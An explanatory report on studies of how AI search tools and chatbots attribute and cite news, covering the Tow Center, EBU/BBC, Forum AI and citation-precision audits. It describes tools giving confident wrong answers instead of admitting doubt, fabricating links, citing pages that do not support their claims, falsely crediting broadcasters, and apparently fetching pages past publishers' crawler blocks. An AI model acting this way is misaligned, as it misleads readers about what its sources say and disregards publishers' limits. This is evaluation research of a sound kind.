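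ChatGPT got 134 of its 200 answers wrong, signalled doubt in 15 and never declined to answer. A few months earlier, it had given 153 wrong answers and signalled doubt in seven. The difference is weak evidence that ChatGPT improved, because the two tests used different excerpts and grading. In the earlier test, the researchers checked whether ChatGPT gave the right date. In the later one, they instead checked whether it identified the right article.

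DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts. Every tool except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to report that it couldn't find the article.

### Broken links and copied articles

AI search tools sometimes identify the right article but fail to link to it. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited web addresses that led to error pages. Grok 3 produced 154 such citations in response to 200 queries, often after identifying the article correctly, so some of its 94 per cent error rate comes from bad links. The other tools gave far fewer dead links, though Grok 2 often linked to a publisher's home page instead of the article.

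Columbia Journalism Review describes many of these addresses as fabricated. News article addresses often contain a date, a section name and words from the headline, so a model can make up a convincing one just as it makes up a DOI. A tool that copied addresses from its search results would rarely make this mistake, so the dead links suggest that Grok 3 and Gemini generated at least some addresses themselves.

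The tools sometimes cited a copy of an article instead of the original. News organisations often let other sites republish their work, which is called syndication. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of the ten excerpts from the *Texas Tribune*, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy for one of the ten.

A reader who only wants to check a quotation can use a syndicated copy almost as well as the original, but the original's publisher loses the visit and may lose the credit. If the graders marked links to authorised copies as wrong, the error rates include some answers that most readers would have found good enough.

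Unauthorised copies are a more serious problem. In the 2024 test, the researchers asked ChatGPT about a quotation from an interactive *New York Times* article on an endangered whale species. The *Times* had blocked OpenAI's crawlers. ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a website that, according to Columbia Journalism Review, had plagiarised the whole article. A reader who followed the link would have found the exact quotation credited to the wrong source.

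### How a tool can be right more often and wrong more often

Copilot had the second-lowest error rate of the eight tools, largely because it declined to answer more than half of the queries. The comparison below uses TechSpot's breakdown for Copilot and some percentages it gives for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figures for partly wrong and incomplete answers are calculated from its total of 134 wrong answers.

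| Result | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 104 |
| Correct | 56 | 16 |
| Correct but incomplete | 10 | 0 |
| Partially incorrect | 20 | 14 |
| Completely incorrect | 114 | 66 |
| Wrong, share of all 200 queries | 67% | 40% |
| Wrong, share of answers given | 67% | 83% |

Copilot's error rate is much lower than ChatGPT's across all queries, but higher across only the queries that each tool answered. TechSpot puts Copilot's error rate at roughly 70 per cent, counting only the completely incorrect answers among the 96 it gave. ChatGPT found more than three times as many of the articles as Copilot but also gave more wrong answers, 134 against 80.

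Abstention also explains an odd result for paid products. Perplexity Pro, which cost $20 a month, and Grok 3, which cost $40, gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, Perplexity and Grok 2, but also more wrong ones. A tool that declines fewer queries can give more of both. The made-up figures below illustrate this with 200 queries.

| Result | Free tool | Paid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 80 | 20 |
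| Right | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong | 70 | 110 |
| Right, share of queries | 25% | 35% |
| Wrong, share of queries | 35% | 55% |
| Right, share of answers given | 42% | 39% |

The paid tool answers 60 more queries than the free one, 20 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, both tools score 15. If a wrong answer loses more than half a point, the free tool scores higher. Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks deduct nothing for errors, so the paid tool would rank first on those benchmarks.

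The real figures for Grok fit this account. At the rates in the earlier table, Grok 2 gave about 154 wrong answers and Grok 3 about 188, leaving about 46 and 12 other queries. Grok 3 therefore gave at most about 12 correct answers. Grok 2 gave fewer, so it must have given an incomplete answer, or none, to at least 35 queries. Compared with Grok 2, Grok 3 gave at most a dozen more correct answers and about 34 more wrong ones.

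This is weak evidence that paying for a tool makes it more confidently wrong. The study includes only two pairs of free and paid products. The gap between Perplexity (37 per cent) and Perplexity Pro (45 per cent) could be due to chance. The gap between the two versions of Grok is too large to be due to chance, but Grok 3 was a newer model still in beta, so price was not the only difference between them.

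### What happens when a publisher blocks the crawler

A website can include a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The file can set different rules for each crawler by name, so a newspaper can disallow OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and still allow Google's. These rules are requests with no legal force, and a crawler can ignore them. A publisher also needs to know a crawler's name to single it out, and the names of those used by DeepSeek and the two versions of Grok were not public.

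Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar expected the tools to identify articles from publishers that allowed their crawlers and to decline to identify the rest. They found many exceptions to both expectations. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the publisher blocked Perplexity's crawlers and had no agreement with the company.

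A correct answer doesn't prove that a crawler ignored robots.txt, because the tool may have found the passage in a syndicated copy or on another site that quoted the article. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, for example, but ChatGPT cited a version of one of its articles on Yahoo News. It is harder to explain this way how Perplexity identified all ten paywalled articles from *National Geographic*. The developer Robb Knight and the magazine *Wired* also reported evidence in 2024 that Perplexity ignored robots.txt. Perplexity says it respects the file, and did not reply to the Tow Center's request for comment about *National Geographic*.

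Access didn't guarantee a correct answer either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, probably because Microsoft's Bing search engine uses the same one and blocking it would have removed their articles from Bing as well. Yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool. Ten publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Some of its failures were refusals, under company policy, to discuss excerpts that seemed to be about politics. Most of these two tools' failures must have arisen after crawling, in the search, the model or the rules about what it may answer.

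More recent evidence suggests that blocking seems to keep a publisher out of some AI search tools but not others. The think tank IPPR put news questions to four tools and reported in *Revealed* that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC. OpenAI said that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that Perplexity often cited the BBC in the same study, although the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers.

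AI browsers, which can open pages and carry out tasks for a user, make blocking even harder. The Tow Center warned in Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) that crawler blocks and paywalls no longer keep AI systems out. However, in a passage that Futurism quotes from the piece, the standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity responded that they couldn't open one blocked article.

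### Licensing deals

Some publishers have agreed to let AI companies use their articles in return for payment or a share of revenue. These deals often give the company a direct feed of the articles, which should help its tool identify them more reliably. *Time* had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers whose articles the tools identified most accurately, though none of the two companies' tools identified all ten excerpts correctly.

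Results for the *San Francisco Chronicle* were much worse. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no link for it, although the newspaper allows OpenAI's search crawler and its owner, Hearst, has a partnership with OpenAI. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT also often misrepresented or wrongly cited articles from the *New York Post* and *The Atlantic*, which both had deals with OpenAI and allowed all its crawlers.

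These cases show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation. Deals may still make a difference, because ten excerpts are too few to judge a single publisher. Across all 20 publishers, ChatGPT gave a correct or incomplete answer about a third of the time. At that rate, about two of the 20 would have one or no such answers by chance, so chance could explain the *Chronicle*'s result. *Time*'s good result could also be partly luck.

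Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that the AI companies intended to present their partners' content accurately but had not promised to be right every time.

### Objections to the test

OpenAI called the first study "an atypical test of our product" and said misattribution was hard to address without the data and methodology, which it accused the Tow Center of withholding. The Tow Center replied that it had described its methods and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication. It released the data with the article.

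For the second study, the researchers contacted every company whose tool they tested. Only OpenAI and Microsoft answered, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI repeated that it supports publishers and works with them to make citations more accurate, and Microsoft said that it respects robots.txt. Nolan, a *Fortune* reporter, also asked four of the companies for comment, outside normal American working hours, and got no immediate reply (*AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, 2025).

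OpenAI is right that the task is unusual, since few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find out which newspaper printed it. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar accept that their design may not reflect typical behaviour, but defend it as a task that an ordinary search engine does easily. They kept only excerpts that Google had already found, so the study doesn't measure how often Google fails. It does show that the articles were available to a tool that searched for the exact words. A tool that shortens or rewords the excerpt in its search query may lose the match that makes the task easy for Google.

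Any of several reports of the same event may answer an ordinary news question, so the error rates for finding one particular article can't be applied to everyday answers. This objection applies less to the researchers' findings about abstention, because a tool that can't find the source could say so, however odd or difficult the question is. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar had expected some failures, particularly with blocked publishers, but also expected the tools to decline or express doubt in those cases.

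The researchers also ran each query only once per tool, and they acknowledge that a second run would probably produce different answers. The result for a single excerpt is therefore close to anecdotal, but a tool's overall rate is more reliable because random differences between 200 answers largely cancel out. ChatGPT's rate of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, if the answers are independent. A repeat in the same week could have changed the order of Copilot and Perplexity Pro, but it is very unlikely to have brought Grok 3 level with Perplexity.

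### Do the figures still describe current tools?

The age of the products is a bigger limitation. The researchers ran the second test in February 2025, and Howard, who expected the tools to improve, told them, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be." The tools will likely improve, but a new model wouldn't necessarily fix every fault the test found. Whether a link works also depends on how the search software passes addresses to the model, and how often a tool declines to answer depends partly on its developer's decisions.

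Repeating the test on the same excerpts would show how much has changed. Columbia Journalism Review lists several later articles by Chandrasekar on AI and news, but none repeats the test. Other newer studies, such as EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by a group of public broadcasters, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), examine answers to news questions, a different task.

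Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains one reason newer products were still inconsistent in January 2026. Chatbots search the web for some queries but not others, because searching is slow and expensive. A few hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. If a tool doesn't search when given an excerpt from a recent article, it can only guess at the source.

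Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested how four newer models with web search credit journalism. They used 140 articles that seven Canadian news outlets published in February 2026. For each article, they asked a general question about the topic, a question that mentioned specific facts from the article, and a question that named the outlet. They asked each question with and without a request for sources, which produced 3,360 answers. All four models were cheap and fast, and the researchers used them through the companies' APIs, not the consumer apps.

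| Model | Linked to Canadian news, general question | Linked, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 45% | 91% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 64% | 97% |

When asked a general question, the models named the outlet that published the article only 1 to 16 per cent of the time. Bridgman and Owen conclude that models can credit their sources and that developers have chosen not to make this the default. Models credit their sources more often when users ask them to, although asking made almost no difference to the links Gemini and Claude provided.

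These percentages can't be compared with the Tow Center's because Bridgman and Owen counted a link to any Canadian news site, even if it led to the wrong article, and in the most favourable condition the question already named the outlet. A model could score well there and still fail to trace an unlabelled excerpt. The results do show that providing a link and naming the source are separate achievements, a distinction the Tow Center's combined error rate hides.

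In another part of the study, Bridgman and Owen switched web search off and asked about news from after each model's training data ended, so the only honest response was to admit ignorance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a substantive answer for 7 per cent of these stories, GPT-5-mini for 72 per cent and Grok 4 Fast for 68 per cent. Most of what GPT-5-mini and Grok wrote was wrong. When asked about Calgary's June 2024 water crisis, which began with a burst water main, GPT-5-mini described flash floods that had overwhelmed the storm drains.

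The companies' most capable models guessed less. OpenAI's gave answers for 24 per cent of the stories and xAI's for 41 per cent. Among the paid tools of early 2025, the more expensive product was more likely to guess. The tasks are too different to show a trend, but the results suggest that how often a model declines to answer depends on how its developer trained and configured it, not simply on its price or ability.

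## How well do AI assistants source their answers to ordinary news questions?

When journalists graded AI answers to everyday news questions in mid-2025, they found a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent of them. The rate was 72 per cent for Google's Gemini and between 15 and 24 per cent for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer products. The largest test of 2026 covered which outlets the chatbots cite, but not whether those outlets support the answers.

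A question such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" has hundreds of acceptable sources, unlike the excerpts in the Tow Center's tests, so the grader has to open the links and decide whether they support the answer.

### The broadcasters' study

The BBC led the largest study of this kind by journalists, together with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU published the results in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They used 30 core questions based on real audience searches, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not try to trick the AI assistants.

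Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered free users no choice of model. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block the assistants' crawlers lifted those blocks for the test.

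Some broadcasters added questions on local news, which brought the total to 3,062 graded answers. The main results cover only the 2,709 answers to the core questions. The 271 journalists who graded them did not know which assistant had written which answer. They rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
- sourcing
- whether it separated fact from opinion
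- whether it gave enough context
- whether it added value judgements that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster

An issue was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31 per cent), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). The table gives the share of each assistant's answers with a significant issue. The last three columns are calculated from the study's counts, and the column for quotations covers only answers that contained one.

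| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with a significant sourcing problem. Without it, the overall rate of such problems would be 18 per cent. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, excluding quotations, so an assistant can evidently get the news mostly right and still leave readers with no good way to check it.

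The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45 per cent, higher than the study does. That figure includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little context. The study measures misrepresentation more narrowly and found that 15 per cent of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content introduced significant inaccuracies, including faulty quotations.

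### What counted as a sourcing problem

The journalists judged whether an assistant's sources supported the claims in its answer. Any answer without a direct source, meaning a link to a specific page or piece of content, also counted as having a significant sourcing problem.

A companion guide, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the sourcing failures into 14 types under five headings.

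| Heading | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | No sources at all; no source for a key claim | Copilot described the debate over Viktor Orbán's leadership style without giving a source |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant, outdated, satirical, partisan or poorly edited sources; too many or too few | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006 |
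| No support | The source does not contain or support the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports that were in neither of its two sources |
| Hard to check | Paywalled pages, home pages, search results or pages in another language; links that never existed | ChatGPT linked to articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP confirmed do not exist |
| Wrong attribution | Crediting an organisation without linking to it; crediting a broadcaster with a news agency's work; wrongly claiming that a broadcaster has no coverage | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies |

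This is a much broader standard than the four tests of a citation. A satirical column can exist, open correctly and contain the claim an assistant cites it for, and still be a bad source for a factual answer. The study does not break down the 31 per cent by type, so the figure can't be read as a rate of unsupported citations.

A single answer could fail in several ways. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked in Swedish who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before. It cited Wikipedia's article about Yle for part of the answer, but the article did not contain the claim. According to the toolkit, a source that ChatGPT cited contained the right name.

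Answers with more links were not necessarily better sourced. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the "Gulf of America", but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 outbreak of mumps. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that create an impression of research without supporting the claims.

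Gemini's most common fault was naming a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed causes "according to CBC News". None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's journalists could not find the statements in their own coverage, except in interviews with experts. Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims of this sort in 54 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent.

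Gemini also gave no direct source in 42 per cent of its answers, and the study counted all of these as significant sourcing problems. About another 30 per cent of its answers had a link but still had significant sourcing problems, which is roughly half of its answers with links. Gemini would therefore have had the highest rate of these problems even if the study had ignored missing links.

### Did the assistants improve after the BBC's first test?

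The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. According to Owen (2025) at the journalism site Nieman Lab, the BBC opened its website to the assistants, prompted them to use BBC articles where possible, and had its own journalists, all experts in the topics, review the answers.

One study found significant issues in 51 per cent of 362 answers from AI assistants. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the rate ranged from just above 40 per cent for Perplexity to more than 60 per cent for Gemini. According to DW, a German broadcaster that joined a later study, almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

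It is fairer to compare that 51 per cent with the BBC's share of the later study, because the study's overall figure of 45 per cent covers 22 broadcasters. The BBC's share was 237 answers to core and local questions, and the rate among them was 37 per cent. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall of 14 percentage points, though the true change could be from about 6 to 22 points.

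Better products are one likely reason. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 per cent. ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved on sourcing, and all three ended between 10 and 15 per cent. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell from 46 to 25 per cent. However, ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate, and the fall in accuracy problems for all four together, from 31 to 25 per cent, could be due to chance.

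The questions may also have become easier. The EBU acknowledges that coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. The choice of question made a large difference in the full study, where 47 per cent of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The definitions of some measures also changed slightly between the two tests.

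The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first test and free ones in the second. If the paid versions were better, the comparison understates how much the assistants improved.

Gemini linked to its sources much more often on BBC questions in the second test than in the first. In the first test, 25 answers had no direct source, most of them from Gemini, compared with one in the second. But Gemini's rate of significant sourcing problems on BBC questions stayed at about 47 per cent, so the extra links evidently did not fix its sourcing. Its rate across all broadcasters was much higher, at 72 per cent. This may partly reflect language, since the assistants were more likely to include links when they answered in English.

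### Can broadcasters judge answers about their own reporting?

The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The study calls for regulators to hold AI companies to account and for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, and the BBC threatened in June 2025 to sue Perplexity over its use of BBC content, as Tobitt reported in January 2026.

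The graders couldn't see the assistants' names, which kept them from favouring one company over another, so the comparison between Gemini and the rest is fairly reliable. But they knew that every answer came from an AI assistant and may have been harsh on AI in general. The study didn't mix in answers written by journalists, which would have shown how often the same graders fault human work.

Some of the faults matter more to a broadcaster than to its audience. Gemini attributed to VRT an economist's view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. VRT objected that this made it look less neutral. A reader would also want to know whose opinion it was, but might not call the mistake serious. The criterion most closely tied to a broadcaster's reputation is whether an answer contains value judgements that readers could attribute to the broadcaster. Only 6 per cent of the answers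 that referred to the broadcaster's content had a significant issue of this kind, so it can't account for much of the 45 per cent.

The broadcasters were also unusually well placed to check citations, because RTP could ask its online team whether an article had ever existed, and Radio France could compare a quotation with its transcript. The criteria did not penalise an assistant for using other organisations' reporting.

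The request for a particular broadcaster's sources is a stronger reason for caution. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have written "according to CBC News" because the prompt asked for CBC. Few people name a broadcaster when they ask about the news, so Gemini may make such claims less often in ordinary use. The same request could have led Perplexity to fill its list with irrelevant VRT pages. Lifting the crawler blocks also made the test less typical, because assistants normally answer the same questions without some of these broadcasters' articles.

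### How consistent were the graders?

The study gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. To make the grading more consistent, the organisers provided written and video briefings, definitions, and examples of minor and significant issues. Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue was backed by clear evidence and correctly classified, and the central team made a further check. These checks would be better at removing false alarms than at finding problems a grader had missed.

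The rate of significant sourcing problems varied widely between broadcasters, from 14 to 51 per cent across 23 sets of about 118 answers each. Yle graded two of the sets, one in Finnish and one in Swedish. If the true rate had been 31 per cent everywhere, nearly all the sets would have fallen between about 20 and 42 per cent by chance.

Some of this variation probably reflects real differences, such as how well the assistants work in each language and how easily they can find a broadcaster's articles. But the EBU accepts that differences in how strictly people graded probably contributed too, and it warns against ranking countries or languages. The overall average smooths out differences between strict and lenient teams, but it can't show whether the graders as a whole were too strict.

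### Forum AI's test of May 2026

The largest newer test replaced most of the human grading with AI. The company Forum AI ran it under its chief executive, Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. Its report, *Introducing NewsBench*, covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts.

Forum AI worked with former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other specialists to decide what makes a good answer. According to Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the experts applied draft criteria to real answers, and the company revised the criteria where the experts disagreed. It then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 per cent of the time. If the remaining 14 per cent of judgements all differed from the consensus in the same direction, they could shift a measured failure rate by up to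 14 percentage points.

The judges found at least one factual error in about 30 per cent of the answers. When it examined sources, Forum AI looked mainly at what kind of outlet each chatbot cited.

| Measure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, all prompts | 15% |
| The same, foreign-policy prompts | 35% |
| The same, ChatGPT on foreign policy | 51% |
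| The same, Grok on foreign policy | 44% |
| Cited at least one commercial source, all prompts | Over 45% |

Some of these citations are hard to defend. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, on the United States' form of government, and both Claude and Grok cited an ammunition retailer's website on liberals' views of gun regulation. But a state outlet can be a proper source for its government's position, and Forum AI accepts that commercial sources are not always a problem. The measure also depends on how many links an answer contains, because an answer with 20 has more chances to include one such outlet than an answer with three.

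Citing good outlets did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41 per cent of its answers contained a factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate, 9 per cent, despite citing state-controlled outlets in half of its foreign-policy answers. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were among the most likely to contain buried errors.

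The most widely reported result was a failure rate of 90 per cent on questions about elections. An answer failed if it had a factual error, a political slant or a poor choice of source. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent had a factual error, so at least 54 per cent of the election answers must have failed only for slant or choice of source. Judgements of slant are particularly easy to dispute. Some prompts were also political statements, such as "voter ID laws protect democracy", rather than ordinary news questions.

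### Other tests in 2026

Newer models can be accurate on questions with a fixed answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. Many of the models chose the right option more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Stanford HAI, though they did worse in Hindi and much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. These scores don't measure whether the cited pages support the answers, so a model could score well and still source its answers poorly.

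AI companies dispute what graders count as a failure. In August 2026, after NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested how chatbots handle foreign propaganda, Google objected that many "failed" answers had given useful context and links. Google also said the test queries were rare, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The objection about rare queries applies less to the broadcasters' study, which took its questions from real searches.

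The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still relies on the 2025 figures. Repeating the study would take a lot of work, since some of the journalists said checking a single answer could take several hours.

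## Do the pages cited by AI search tools support the claims attached to them?

Many cited pages don't support the claims attached to them, though the failure rate depends heavily on the product and on how researchers measure it. In spring 2026, about 11 per cent of claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the cited pages. In long research reports by leading models from 2025 and early 2026, an AI judge rejected between 23 and 61 per cent of the citations. Nearly all the links in those reports worked, and most led to pages on the right subject.

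### Citation recall and citation precision

The exact definitions of citation recall and citation precision for AI search tools come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

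Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and require a source for any statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They don't require one for questions to the user or a chatbot's remarks about itself.

A citation normally counts towards precision only if it supports the whole statement. Citations that each support part of a statement also count, as long as together they support all of it and none does so alone. The made-up answer below, about a bridge, has four statements and five citations.

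| Statement | Citations | Content of the cited pages | Statement fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 and has six lanes. | 1 and 2 | Page 1 has the year, page 2 the number of lanes | Yes | 2 |
| It cost £4 million to build. | 3 | Page 3 has the same figure | Yes | 1 |
| Workers repaint it every ten years. | 4 and 5 | Page 4 mentions repainting but not how often; page 5 is about another bridge | No | 0 |
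| It carries 90,000 vehicles a day. | None | – | No | 0 |

Recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent, and precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. The last statement has no citation, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. Adding an irrelevant sixth citation to the second statement would reduce precision to 50 per cent and leave recall unchanged. A tool that cited hundreds of pages after every sentence could have high recall but very low precision. If it cited only one page in a long answer, and that page supported its statement, precision would be 100 per cent and recall would be close to zero.

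Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. They show whether a reader can confirm it from the pages provided.

### The first audit, in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat (now Copilot), NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. ChatGPT and Google's Bard did not yet cite sources in their answers. Each tool got the same 1,450 queries, which included old Google searches, requests for simple explanations posted on Reddit, debate topics, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

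Liu and colleagues recruited 34 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all of whom first had to pass a training exercise. One person judged each answer, which took about four minutes. To test consistency, three people judged each of 250 answers, and pairs of judges agreed more than 82 per cent of the time.

| Tool | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
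| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Average recall rises to 65 per cent without YouChat, which often gave no citations at all. Recall was also higher for Google searches with a short factual answer (63.4 per cent) than for the All Souls essay questions (44.3 per cent), which no single web page is likely to answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tools write unsupported statements when the search finds no page that answers the question.

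Tools with more precise citations tended to be rated less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the best precision and the lowest helpfulness rating, while YouChat had the worst precision and the highest rating. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited, so its sentences were easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

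The study concludes that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The correlation of −0.96 doesn't fully support this, because it is calculated from the averages of only four tools, which reveal little about individual answers. The helpfulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points. But the judges rated helpfulness before they checked the citations, so the study does show that people can find an answer helpful without noticing that its sources fail to support it.

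### Search tools and deep research modes in August 2025

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Of these, 168 questions were on debated issues, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The systems were three ordinary search tools (Bing Chat, Perplexity and You.com), GPT-5 with web search, and five deep research or extended-reasoning modes.

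For each answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid shows which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other shows which sources support it. Most of their eight measures come from these grids.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions that lack points for one side |
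| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in very confident language |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Listed sources without which some statement would lose its support |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement |
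| Citation thoroughness | Of all the cases where a listed source supports a statement, those that the answer cites |

Citation accuracy is almost the same as citation precision. The measure of unsupported statements is not simply the reverse of citation recall, because a statement with no citation, or with the wrong one, still counts as supported if any source in the list supports it.

| System | Statements per answer | Citations per statement | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
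|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 1.4 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 0.8 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 0.3 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 0.2 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 0.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 34.9 | 0.4 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |

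The three ordinary search tools had citation accuracy between 40 and 68 per cent, and 23 to 47 per cent of their relevant statements were unsupported. Deep research didn't have a consistent effect. GPT-5's citations were much more accurate in deep research mode than in search mode, but the rate of unsupported statements in Perplexity's deep research answers was about twice that of the worst ordinary search tool.

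GPT-5, the default judge, checked about 80,000 pairs of statements and sources to decide whether the source supported the statement, although an appendix names GPT-4 as the judge. Two people repeated 100 of these checks, and their judgements correlated with the model's at 0.62. If the people and the model each accepted about half the pairs, that correlation would mean they agreed on roughly 81 per cent. A judge with that much error can still distinguish between rates of 12.5 and 97.5 per cent, but small gaps between products mean little. GPT-5 may also have judged its own answers too leniently.

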